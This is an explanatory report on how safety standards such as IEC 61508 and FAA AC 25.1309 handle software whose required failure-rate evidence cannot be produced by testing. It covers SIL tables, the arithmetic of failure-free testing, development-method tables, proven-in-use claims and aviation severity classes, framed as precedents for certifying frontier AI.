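# When a Safety Standard's Required Evidence Cannot Be Produced: Precedents for Frontier AI

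## Numerical safety targets and why some evidence cannot be produced

Manufacturers and regulators use safety standards to decide whether a technology is safe enough to put into service. Many standards set a maximum rate of dangerous failures, either per hour or per occasion on which the equipment has to act. The manufacturer must then supply the required evidence, meaning the proof that a standard or rule asks for before a technology may be used. This is routine for a relay or a valve, but nobody has found a way to do it for complex software or human operators at the strictest levels. Certifiers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries encountered this problem decades ago and responded in different ways. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now raises the same problem.

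### How "safe enough" becomes a number

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems that contain electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as emergency shut-down systems and railway signals. Several industries have their own versions. The current edition, the second, dates from 2010. The third will probably be published in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The Albanian standards directorate (DPS) lists its software part, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, as registered for formal approval in June 2026.

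The calculation begins with tolerable risk, which IEC (2022), in an overview of the standard, defines as the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Engineers estimate how often harm would occur without protection. A safety function has to reduce that frequency to the tolerable level. It is a single specified protective action, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Suppose an unprotected machine would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years. To do so, it can fail on at most one in 80 of the occasions when it has to act, which is a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0125.

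IEC 61508 sorts such requirements into four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below are as reproduced by the software company itemis and the industrial equipment supplier Pepperl+Fuchs, and the risk-reduction factors come from the IEC's overview.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
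| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The pfd column is for functions that have to act once a year or less, such as an emergency shut-down. The hourly column is for functions that act more often or run continuously. A SIL applies to one safety function, not to the whole plant, so the machine in the example needs a SIL 1 function even if other functions on the same site need SIL 3.

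Aviation has a stricter and better-known figure. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane. Its average probability should be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The figure goes back to rough estimates that British regulators made for Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, which left one per ten million hours for all system failures. They then assumed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in no more than a hundred ways and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. They could derive this figure without considering whether a test could check it.

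### Random and systematic failures

Whether a test can check a numerical safety target depends on how the system fails. Engineers use the term "random failure" for failures caused by physical wear, such as corroded contacts and worn bearings. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes IEC 61508's definition of a random failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware. Nobody can predict when one particular relay will break, but a large batch of relays breaks at a steady rate. If a laboratory runs 1,000 identical relays for 1,000 hours each and ten of them break, it has a million relay-hours of data and can estimate a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours. The estimate also applies to the next relay off the production line, because the same physical process will wear it out.

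A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or operation, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Replacing the part does not help, because the new copy contains the same mistake. Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documents removes the mistake. If a thousand copies of a program receive the same input, they will all give the same wrong answer, so they count as one observation. Experience with other programs is also of little use, because each has its own mistakes.

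Mistakes of this kind cause a large share of failures. The IEC's overview cites a study of 34 control-system incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which traced 44% of them to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 6% to installation and commissioning. Nearly two thirds of the failures therefore originated before the system entered service. The sample is small and includes only cases where something had already gone wrong, but it is enough to show that a standard concerned only with wear would miss many causes of failure.

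According to a note in IEC 61508, which Ladkin also quotes, the rate of random hardware failures can be predicted with reasonable accuracy, but the rate of systematic failures cannot. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, treats systematic failures as probabilistic too, and thinks the terminology has misled people into seeing a program as simply right or wrong. "Systematic" describes the mechanism, in which a given input triggers a given fault every time. The user still experiences an uncertain series of failures, because nobody knows when the triggering input will next arrive. A program therefore has a failure rate, but only relative to an operational profile, the range and frequency of inputs and conditions that it meets in use, so the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another.

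If Littlewood is right, and the argument seems hard to refute, then it is meaningful to ask for a software failure rate. The obstacle is the amount of observation needed to estimate it.

### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

Suppose a function fails with probability *p* each time it has to act, and that each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a failure probability of *p* or worse must pick *n* large enough that a function as bad as that would rarely get through. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means one time in twenty:

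$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. For 99% confidence, the tester replaces 0.05 with 0.01 and needs about 4.6/*p* trials, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. For a function that runs continuously, the tester counts hours instead of trials.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply the rule to the SIL bands. These are the failure-free records that would show a function to be just inside each band:

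| SIL | Demands without failure (95% / 99%) | Hours without failure (95% / 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 / 46 | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| 2 | 300 / 460 | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| 3 | 3,000 / 4,600 | 30 million / 46 million |
| 4 | 30,000 / 46,000 | 300 million / 460 million |

The testing in the left-hand column is feasible. A laboratory that can simulate demands quickly might run 46,000 of them. But the bottom right-hand entry, 300 million hours, would take about 34,000 years on one unit. For the aviation figure of one in a billion per hour, the rule gives three billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit running day and night. A thousand units running side by side would still need 340 years.

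All of this assumes that the program doesn't fail during the test. If it fails once and the engineers don't change it, the requirement at 95% confidence rises from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*. If they repair it, Littlewood argues that the cautious course is to treat it as a new program and restart the count from zero, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed.

In a 1993 article on ultra-high dependability, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same limit through a different argument. They used Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an opinion about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If an assessor at first regards every failure rate as equally likely and then watches a system run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives a further *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). On this reasoning, a system that has run for a year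 without failure has an even chance of getting through the next year. To bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to one in a billion, the assessor needs about a billion hours of operation without failure.

An assessor who starts out more confident can stop testing sooner, but then most of the final confidence existed before the test, and someone has to defend it. To address this weakness, Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation across a collection of starting opinions. This protects a certifier against relying on a single starting opinion that was too generous.

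These limits apply to what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service, and engineers may well achieve more than they can demonstrate. Littlewood cites civil aircraft whose service records bore out their makers' earlier claims, but also the Ariane 5 rocket, where engineers who were no less competent got it wrong. The two cases can look alike when someone has to decide whether to put a system into service.

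### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined the available ways to quantify the reliability of life-critical real-time software and ruled out each one. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. This is ten times stricter than a target of one failure in a billion hours.

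Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not enough to make the test practical. The expected wait is about 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, 11,400 years with a hundred, and 114 years with ten thousand. Butler and Finelli add that budgets for fault-tolerant systems rarely allow more than ten copies. Even these figures are optimistic, since a test that stops at the first failure is the shortest possible one and carries very large statistical errors.

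For some systems, testers can shorten the test by running inputs faster than real life would supply them. If a function receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.32 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. But the application fixes the input rate, and a digital flight control system processes ten or more inputs a second, so its expected test time is still over a million years. Systems that receive inputs rarely also tend to need longer for each one, and the tester has to work out whether every answer was correct. Even so, a protection system that acts a few times in its life is much easier to test than a controller that runs continuously.

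A third idea is to use the history of debugging. Engineers run a program until it fails, repair it, run it again, and fit a curve, called a reliability growth model, to the improvement. They hope to extrapolate the curve to the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted line, each repair cuts the failure probability to about a quarter of what it was. At ten inputs a second, the target is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the line reaches only after engineers have removed 23 bugs. Finding the 23rd would take about 10¹⁴ test cases, or roughly 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these estimates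 depend on the model fitting perfectly far outside the range of the data.

Debugging finds the frequent faults first, so the faults that remain are rare and removing them improves reliability less and less. Littlewood cites a study of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Although a program with only one such fault would be excellent, thousands of them together cause regular failures, and no amount of ordinary testing will find most of them.

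The remaining option is redundancy, which works very well against random failure. Three separate teams each write a version of the program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system's probability of failing in a given hour is about one in a hundred million, and the reliability required of each version is modest enough to test. But without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the hourly probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred.

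Knight and Leveson had already tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent versions would, and the experimenters rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Teams make similar mistakes, and, as Littlewood explains, some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. The experiments agree that several versions are better than one, but nobody can tell how much better in a given case.

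A more careful set of teams might do well enough, but they could not prove it. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers would credit the system with a reliability hundreds of times better than the true one. Such experiments can show that fairly unreliable programs do not fail independently, but they can never establish that very reliable ones do.

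An engineer can rule out a whole class of mistakes without sampling by proving mathematically that a program matches its specification. But the proof does not show that the specification is correct, and the Health and Safety Executive traced 44% of the incidents it studied to the specification. Littlewood adds that proofs can contain errors.

Butler and Finelli end with a choice between lowering the requirement to a level that testers can check and giving up on measuring it by experiment. They find neither option very appealing.

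### Four reasons for missing evidence

Required evidence may not exist for several reasons, and the rarity of a failure is in some ways the simplest. Everyone agrees on what the failure would look like and the test is legal, so the only obstacle is how long testing would take. Testing more units or running faster trials helps, though it may still not be enough.

The problem is worse when future use differs from past use, because a longer record may then still cover the wrong conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of future inputs must be identical to that of past ones, not merely similar. Some critical software stops performing its safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The maker's operating logs will normally contain no such episodes. If a new customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the software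 will fail each time, however well everything else matches. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working as intended.

Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, more than twice what SIL 3 requires at 99% confidence. Each run, from start-up to shut-down, is one enormous sequence of timed inputs that will almost certainly never recur, and they cannot see how anyone would show that future inputs will match past ones. They may be asking for too much. A sample can support conclusions about inputs it does not contain if the same process generates both, though someone would still have to show that it does.

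In other cases the test is possible but not permitted. An airline cannot set fire to a cabin full of passengers to measure how many escape, and a government that has given up explosive nuclear tests cannot detonate a sample of warheads to measure how many fail. Engineers instead use drills, simulations and tests of parts, and the value of this evidence depends on how closely these substitutes resemble the real event.

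Finally, there may be no agreed definition of failure. The 3/*p* rule counts trials without a failure, so someone must be able to classify every trial correctly, and Ladkin and Littlewood make perfect failure detection a condition of using the rule. This can be difficult even in a chemical plant. If a faulty sensor reports a temperature spike and the relief valve stays shut when it should open, the safety function has failed, even though the reactor was never hot and nobody was in danger. Whether that counts depends on whether the rule is about failures or about dangerous failures, and Ladkin and Littlewood find IEC 61508 itself confusing on this point. When people disagree about what a technology's correct output is, they cannot count failure-free trials until they resolve the disagreement.

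### Five ways to respond

A certifier must still make a decision when the required evidence cannot be produced. One option is exclusion, which means barring a technology from a safety function because the evidence is missing. Similarly, a pharmacist may refuse to resell returned tablets because nobody can prove how the customer stored them, even though they may be fine.

In a carve-out, the rule-maker exempts an item from a numerical rule but allows its use under a different requirement. For example, a canteen might require all food to reach 75 degrees at the core but exempt salad, provided the cooks wash it and serve it the same day. The temperature rule still applies to all other food.

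A waiver is permission to proceed without meeting a requirement, with a named authority accepting the remaining risk. For example, if a school trip requires two first-aiders and only one turns up, the head teacher can sign a waiver so the trip can go ahead. The requirement still applies to the next trip.

Substitute evidence is a different kind of evidence that the certifier accepts in place of what the standard requires. For example, a bank may accept two years of rent receipts from a borrower who has no credit history. In engineering, when testing cannot establish a system's failure rate, the substitute is often development assurance, which is confidence based on how people specified, built and checked the system.

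Last, a certifier can set a claim limit, which is a ceiling on the reliability credited to a component, whatever its maker says. Similarly, some motor insurers count no more than five claim-free years towards a discount, so a driver with thirty such years gets the same discount as one with five, even though she may be safer. Certifiers often combine a claim limit with substitute evidence, accepting the evidence but only in support of a modest reliability claim.

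## Software under IEC 61508: graded development methods instead of a failure rate

IEC 61508 accepts substitute evidence for software. Hardware engineers calculate a failure rate and compare it with the target, but software developers don't have to measure how often the program fails. They show instead that they used development methods graded by SIL, and an assessor then treats the target as met.

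### How software gets its grade

Suppose the function that opens a chemical reactor's relief valve has to reduce the risk of a rupture by a factor of 2,000. Its pfd can then be at most 0.0005, so it needs SIL 3.

A sensor measures the pressure, a controller compares it with the limit, and a valve opens if the pressure is too high. For each piece of hardware, engineers estimate the probability that a random failure has disabled it, then add the probabilities. With 0.0001 for the sensor, 0.00005 for the controller's electronics and 0.0003 for the valve, the total is 0.00045, just inside the target. This total includes no figure for the program running on the controller. According to Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity* (2025), which reproduces IEC guidance, assessors generally have to judge software qualitatively.

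The program still receives a grade. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, software that helps carry out a safety function inherits that function's SIL. Unless the developers can show that this software is separate from the rest of the program, the rest inherits the SIL too. A routine that only draws graphs for the operators would then have to meet SIL 3 requirements because it shares a program with the pressure logic.

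Ladkin and Littlewood find this arrangement odd. The SIL sets a reliability requirement for the function, and the function can meet it only if the software is at least that reliable. A program that mishandled one demand in 500 would put the relief function outside SIL 3 even if the sensor and valve never failed. Yet the standard does not require anyone to demonstrate the program's reliability. Ladkin and Littlewood think such demonstrations should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which developers have produced one that satisfied an assessor.

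Part 3 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), which covers software, states in its introduction that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard still allows developers to claim that a safety function achieves its target if they have met all the standard's requirements, which are based on industrial experience and judgement. For a single system, nobody may set a target below 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The IEC committee considered these figures the best that relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

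The numerical target still applies to the whole function, including its software, so this differs from a carve-out. The methods count as proof that the function meets the target, and critics of the standard object mainly to treating them that way.

### Systematic capability and the technique tables

A SIL belongs to a safety function, but a supplier often sells a controller or an operating system without knowing which function it will serve. The standard therefore gives components a separate grade, systematic capability (SC), from SC 1 to SC 4. It expresses confidence that mistakes in the component's design will not prevent a function from meeting a given SIL. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Ladkin, 2020) describes it as a non-numerical quality. An SC 3 component is suitable for a SIL 3 function, but an SC 2 component is not. Broadly, developers can claim a higher SC if they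 used more of the techniques the standard lists.

The lists are in two annexes to Part 3. Annex A has ten tables, which follow the work from the specification of requirements through design, testing and modification to the final assessment. Annex B has nine more detailed ones on subjects such as coding standards, static analysis (examining code without running it) and performance testing. For each technique and each SIL, the tables give one of these labels:

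- "Highly recommended" (HR) means that developers should use the technique or explain why they did not.
- "Recommended" (R) is a weaker form of the same advice.
- A dash means that there is no recommendation for or against.
- "Not recommended" (NR) means that developers should avoid the technique or explain why they used it.

None of these labels is absolute. For the comparable tables in Part 2, Omron explains that developers can leave out a highly recommended technique and still claim compliance, provided they record their reasons. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)*, also allows software assessors to accept an alternative technique that meets the spirit of the standard.

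The guide also reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard. At the lowest level, R1, developers have few or no objective criteria for deciding whether a technique has succeeded. At R2 they have such criteria, such as a measure of how much code the tests exercised. At R3 they can show by systematic reasoning that the software has the required property. SIL 1 and SIL 2 call for R1, SIL 3 for R2 where available, and SIL 4 for the highest rigour available. The same labels apply to the independence of the software's assessors, as the last two rows below show.

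| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical evidence at the suggested rigour | Black-box testing guided by judgement; field trials | Formal proof |
| Assessment by an independent person | Highly recommended | Not recommended |
| Assessment by an independent organisation | No recommendation | Highly recommended |

In black-box testing, testers supply inputs and check the outputs without looking at the code. A formal proof might show that the software never opens the valve below the pressure limit. At SIL 4, a separate organisation should do the assessment, because an assessor who is only a different person from the developer is not independent enough.

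Ladkin, who has worked on the standard in German committees, thinks the general idea is sound. If developers write a program in SPARK, a programming language designed for mathematical checking, and translate it with verified tools, he would rely on the result more than on code from an unsupervised contractor. But he calls the present system "check-boxy", because it records whether developers used a technique, not how or why.

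The entry for "formal methods" shows the difficulty. The tables highly recommend it for the most critical software, but the term covers hundreds of methods. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, imagines a summer intern who uses an established tool to prove that a design meets its requirements, then hands in the work for course credit. The developer has arguably used formal methods, but the intern may have misunderstood the requirements or checked a design that differs from the one in the product. Ladkin would replace the single entry with 26 specific tasks, such as proving that the source code matches the design, and ask developers which ones they had completed. An assessor could then see what each proof established.

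### Three routes to acceptance

The first route is to develop the software to the standard from the start. The developer plans the work around the tables, keeps records at each stage and submits them to an assessor. This suits new software written for a safety function, but much of the software in safety systems is older or was written for another market. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, some process-control software widely used in Europe was not developed to IEC 61508.

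A developer can argue that such software is "proven in use", meaning that its past operation gives enough confidence in its future behaviour. The development records then matter less, because the evidence comes from the finished product.

The remaining route is to assess existing software. The applicant assembles the documentation that the original developers would have produced under the standard, including what the software must do, how it is designed, and the results of tests and analysis. An assessor then judges whether this gives as much confidence as development under the standard would have. This can work well when the source code and design documents are available, but poorly when the supplier keeps them secret.

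Only proof from past use can lead directly to a failure rate. Judging by what assessors told Ladkin, it is also the argument that applicants most often get wrong. The assessors said that many developers wanted to just enter their operating hours and read off a SIL.

### Annex D and the 100 million hours

Annex D of Part 7 gives the method for turning operating hours into a SIL. IEC classes the annex as informative, so developers don't have to follow it. It offers what it calls initial guidelines for existing software with a record of operation. The method uses the 4.6/*p* rule for failure-free testing at 99% confidence.

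Failure detection must be perfect and the distribution of inputs identical. The chance of failure must also have stayed constant, the software must not have changed, and its response to an input must not depend on earlier runs.

The client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system has more than enough hours for SIL 3 under this rule, but the claim fails because it does not meet the rule's conditions. Clock times in the logs never recur, so an analyst would first have to convert them into relative times to compare future runs with past ones. Even then, the record would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible runs, and Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that anyone could show that the new installation's runs will stay within that fraction.

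Even the assumption that each run starts afresh can be wrong. Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up because its random-number generator uses the old contents as a starting value. Ladkin and Littlewood retell a story in which somebody set this memory to zero to tidy it up, and the generator stopped working effectively. A run that begins with data from the previous run is not independent of it, so the standard formula does not strictly apply.

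The distribution must be identical because software has sharp decision points, as Ladkin points out, and a small change in its inputs can produce a completely different response. The maintenance mode described earlier is an example, and the engineer who buys the software may not know which combination of inputs activates it. A nearly identical distribution would be enough for hardware, since a relay in a slightly warmer room wears out only slightly sooner.

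The program that stopped working near a GPS jammer had a different weakness, a dependence on GPS that its developers did not know about. They had no use for location data, had deliberately avoided GPS and had used no library known to rely on it. No operating log would have recorded GPS signal strength, because nobody thought it mattered. A long operating record can therefore depend on a condition that the record does not include.

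These objections are weaker for simple protection software. Some nuclear protection systems start from a fixed state, read a short series of measurements, act if necessary and reset. Each demand is then a separate trial that testers can reproduce. This holds even if the program stores data during a demand, such as recent temperatures to detect a rapid rise, because an analyst can treat the whole series as one input. Annex D is therefore most useful for small functions with a clear beginning and end, and least useful for large general-purpose programs, which tend to have the most operating hours.

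### Whether good methods justify a number

Most developers take the first route, so the standard depends heavily on the link between methods and failure rates. Ladkin argues that nobody has reliably demonstrated a causal connection, since quality also depends on how well people did the work. In *SILs and Software*, Bishop (2005) also finds no technical basis for the link, and considers it an abuse of the standard to claim a SIL's failure rate merely because the developers used the techniques for that SIL.

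Bishop, a software reliability researcher, had a way to check the link without waiting for thousands of years of operation. It starts from the faults left in a program after *T* hours of testing. A fault that would cause failures at a rate *λ* has a probability of e^(−*λT*) of escaping the test, so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is *λ*e^(−*λT*). Frequent faults contribute little because testers will almost certainly have found them, and very rare ones contribute little because they seldom cause a failure. The worst case lies between them, at *λ* = 1/*T*, where the contribution is 1/(e*T*). For *N* remaining faults, the program's failure rate therefore satisfies

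$$\lambda_{\text{program}} \le \frac{N}{eT}$$

provided that testers repair each fault after its first failure and that the operational profile stays the same. After 10,000 hours of testing, a program can meet the hourly SIL 1 target on this bound only if the expected number of dangerous faults is below 0.27. The developers must, in other words, be at least 73% sure that they have left none. For SIL 4 they must be 99.97% sure.

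Bishop applied the formula to a real project whose developers had followed a SIL 1 process. They had written 200,000 lines of new code and found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated from the rate of discovery that 20 to 40 faults remained, one or two of them dangerous. After a final test of 1,060 hours, the formula gave an average of at least 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, whereas SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours. The estimate was probably cautious, because the equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even on an optimistic reading of that record, Bishop put the average at no more than 14,000 hours. The plant was still safe enough because it had other protection.

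Data from one anonymous project are not conclusive, although Bishop describes them as fairly typical of SIL 1 work. He also makes a more general point about program size. Good commercial developers leave about three faults per thousand lines of code, so with the same methods a thousand-line program would have about three faults and a million-line program about 3,000. The two programs are unlikely to fail equally often, yet the tables recommend the same techniques for both.

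Defenders of the standard can point to firms such as Praxis, a British company that had recorded its methods and results for decades. In *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, Ladkin (2010) cites one to three errors per thousand lines for safety-critical software generally and credits Praxis with up to a hundred times fewer. But these results also reflect the firm's culture and the continuity of its staff, which another firm would not acquire by following the standard's tables. Ladkin knew of no reliable measure of very high software quality that depended on methods alone.

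Railways offer a larger body of evidence. European rail standards also assign SILs and prescribe methods for each, and thousands of units built to SIL 4 are in service. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, Short (2019) counted about 300 million operating hours for train-borne control units and 410 million for four types of interlocking, the equipment that prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. He found no accident caused by an unsafe failure of this equipment, but cautiously assumed one, which gives a rate of 1.4 accidents per billion hours. Since no accidents were observed, there is only about 63% confidence that the true rate is below this figure, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is three times as high.

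However, SIL 4 limits dangerous failures, and most of those harm nobody. Records of such failures are scarce, so Short used trains that pass red signals as a guide. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, potentially dangerous cases occurred about 200 times a year and led to four accidents over the whole period, or one accident per 500 cases. If between 100 and 1,000 signalling failures occur for each accident, the calculated rate of dangerous failures is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour, which is the range for SIL 2.

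The true failure rate may be far lower, since Short had no data for many of the units in service. When he added plausible guesses for trackside units and for axle counters, which detect trains by counting their wheels, the rate fell to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, at the edge of the SIL 4 range, but he calls this a conjecture. Even if more data confirmed it, it would still be unclear how much the prescribed methods contributed, because some of the interlockings are older than the standards and the rail software standard prescribes the same methods for SIL 3 as for SIL 4. The record is good evidence that experienced signalling firms build safe equipment, but it cannot show that a higher grade of method produces a tenfold lower failure rate.

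For process plants, the argument rests on more general experience. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) treats the large volume of safety-critical software in use as proof that process-based methods are effective, but gives no failure counts. A good record for the process-control software that did not follow IEC 61508 would be reassuring about that software but would not support the standard's tables.

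The other defence is that there is no better option. Testing cannot establish the strictest targets, and a standard without software requirements would leave assessors with nothing to check. According to Omron's page, the SIL bands also provide a framework for comparing levels of achievement. The lack of a better option seems a good reason to require careful methods, and most of the critics would agree, but it is a much weaker reason to treat the numerical target as achieved.

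Ladkin proposed keeping the development methods but changing the failure rates attached to them. His software levels would start at one failure per thousand hours and end at one per 100,000, so that developers could verify them by testing. At 95% confidence, the lowest level would take 3,000 hours without failure, or about four months on one unit. The highest would take 300,000 hours, or about four months on a hundred units. For anything stricter, developers would have to pass the highest test and also present evidence that their proofs and checks were correct. Bishop also suggested starting the bands at one failure per thousand hours. The drawback is that Ladkin's most reliable tested level would only just reach the least strict end of the present SIL 1 band, so plant designers would have to obtain the rest of the risk reduction from other equipment.

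### Missed opportunities to measure

Ashmore, who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, criticises the standards for a different reason. He argues that some software is simple enough to measure, but developers who merely follow a standard may never try. He accepts that measurement is often impossible, which is why no standard is likely to require it.

He illustrates the problem with a system that fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup B both fail. B has a failure rate of 10⁻² and C has one of 10⁻⁵. Analysts often enter an implausibly low figure for software, such as 10⁻³¹. Nearly all of the risk then appears to come from C, so the engineers will spend their money there. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the program and B fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate for C, and the engineers should spend the money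 on them instead. Even an estimate wrong by a factor of ten would have directed the engineers to the right part of the system.

His team showed that such estimates can take little computing time. It tested a control algorithm that was already in service, running 320 cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no signals has 2²⁷ possible inputs, or about 134 million. At that speed, a 32-core computer could try all of them in under four hours, so no statistical inference would be necessary. For larger programs, 4.61 million successful tests support a failure probability of at most one in a million at 99% confidence, and the same computer could run them in about eight minutes. If a program only monitors a plant and orders a shut-down, testers might try every input that should trigger one and ignore the rest, although they would still have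 to consider the harm from needless shut-downs.

The conditions resemble those for Annex D. The test cases must reflect real use unless they cover every input, and the testers need an automatic way to recognise a wrong answer. Testing also cannot reveal that the requirements were wrong. Ashmore concedes that the method is impractical for continuous real-time software, where the same claim would take 4.61 million hours. His argument therefore covers only small functions with few inputs, but it is persuasive for those, because a developer who could measure a failure rate in an afternoon has little reason to submit only a list of methods.

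### The third edition

The IEC had not finished revising the 2010 edition by early December 2026. It released a draft for comment in autumn 2022 (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). IEC members voted on a later draft of Part 3 between February and May 2025. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's catalogue entry for the new Part 3, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026).

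The new Part 3 incorporates a 2016 technical specification on existing software and extends it to SC 3 and SC 4. It also clarifies the requirements on formal methods and the difference between the SIL a function needs and the systematic capability a component has achieved. Developers will have to analyse possible software failures while designing the program's structure, whereas the 2010 edition left this analysis to the final assessment. IEC has revised Annex D of Part 7 with new wording, explanations and examples, and notes that the scope of Part 1 now includes a clarification on artificial intelligence. None of the listed changes would require developers to measure how often their software fails.

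## Aircraft certification: development assurance and exceptions to the numerical rule

Aviation regulators also accept evidence of careful development for software, but not as proof of a failure rate. Their target of one catastrophe per billion flight hours applies to failures whose rates engineers can estimate, such as worn or broken parts. Software has to meet other requirements, and regulators have exempted a few hazards from the numerical rule.

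### Severity classes and the ban on single failures

In the United States, federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 25.1309 governs airliner systems. It sets most of its limits in words. For example, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". The FAA gives the matching figures in its August 2024 circular, AC 25.1309-1B. The last column of the table shows the software level for each class of failure condition under DO-178C, the aviation industry's software standard.

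| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted probability | Average per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | A few serious injuries or deaths, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
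| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | No limit | E |

The manufacturer lists what each system does, works out what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and assigns a class to each outcome. One system can have outcomes in several classes. An autopilot that switches off may only add to the pilots' work, whereas one that suddenly pushes the nose down may destroy the airplane.

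"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the failure to happen during the entire life of all airplanes of the type. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) connects this definition to the figure of one failure per billion flight hours. A hundred airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If each airplane has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and each failure occurs once per billion hours, the fleet would have about one catastrophe on average. But manufacturers now build some types in the thousands, and a fleet of a thousand would have about ten. The FAA has kept the figure anyway because it considers airliners' safety record acceptable.

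The FAA treats calculated failure probabilities as an aid to engineering judgement, and it will not accept a figure of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The regulation also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however rare that failure is. Designers must assume that any one part may fail on any flight. If the loss of a valve could bring down the airplane, the valve needs a backup, even if it fails only once in a trillion hours. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so three computers running the same faulty program may offer no more protection than one. The FAA makes an exception for failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would dismiss them, but it does not allow the use of probabilities in that judgement. Designers also need not normally consider a single failure that would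 be catastrophic only in extremely remote operating or environmental conditions. The regulation itself exempts a few hazards from the ban, such as bursting engine rotors and jammed flight controls.

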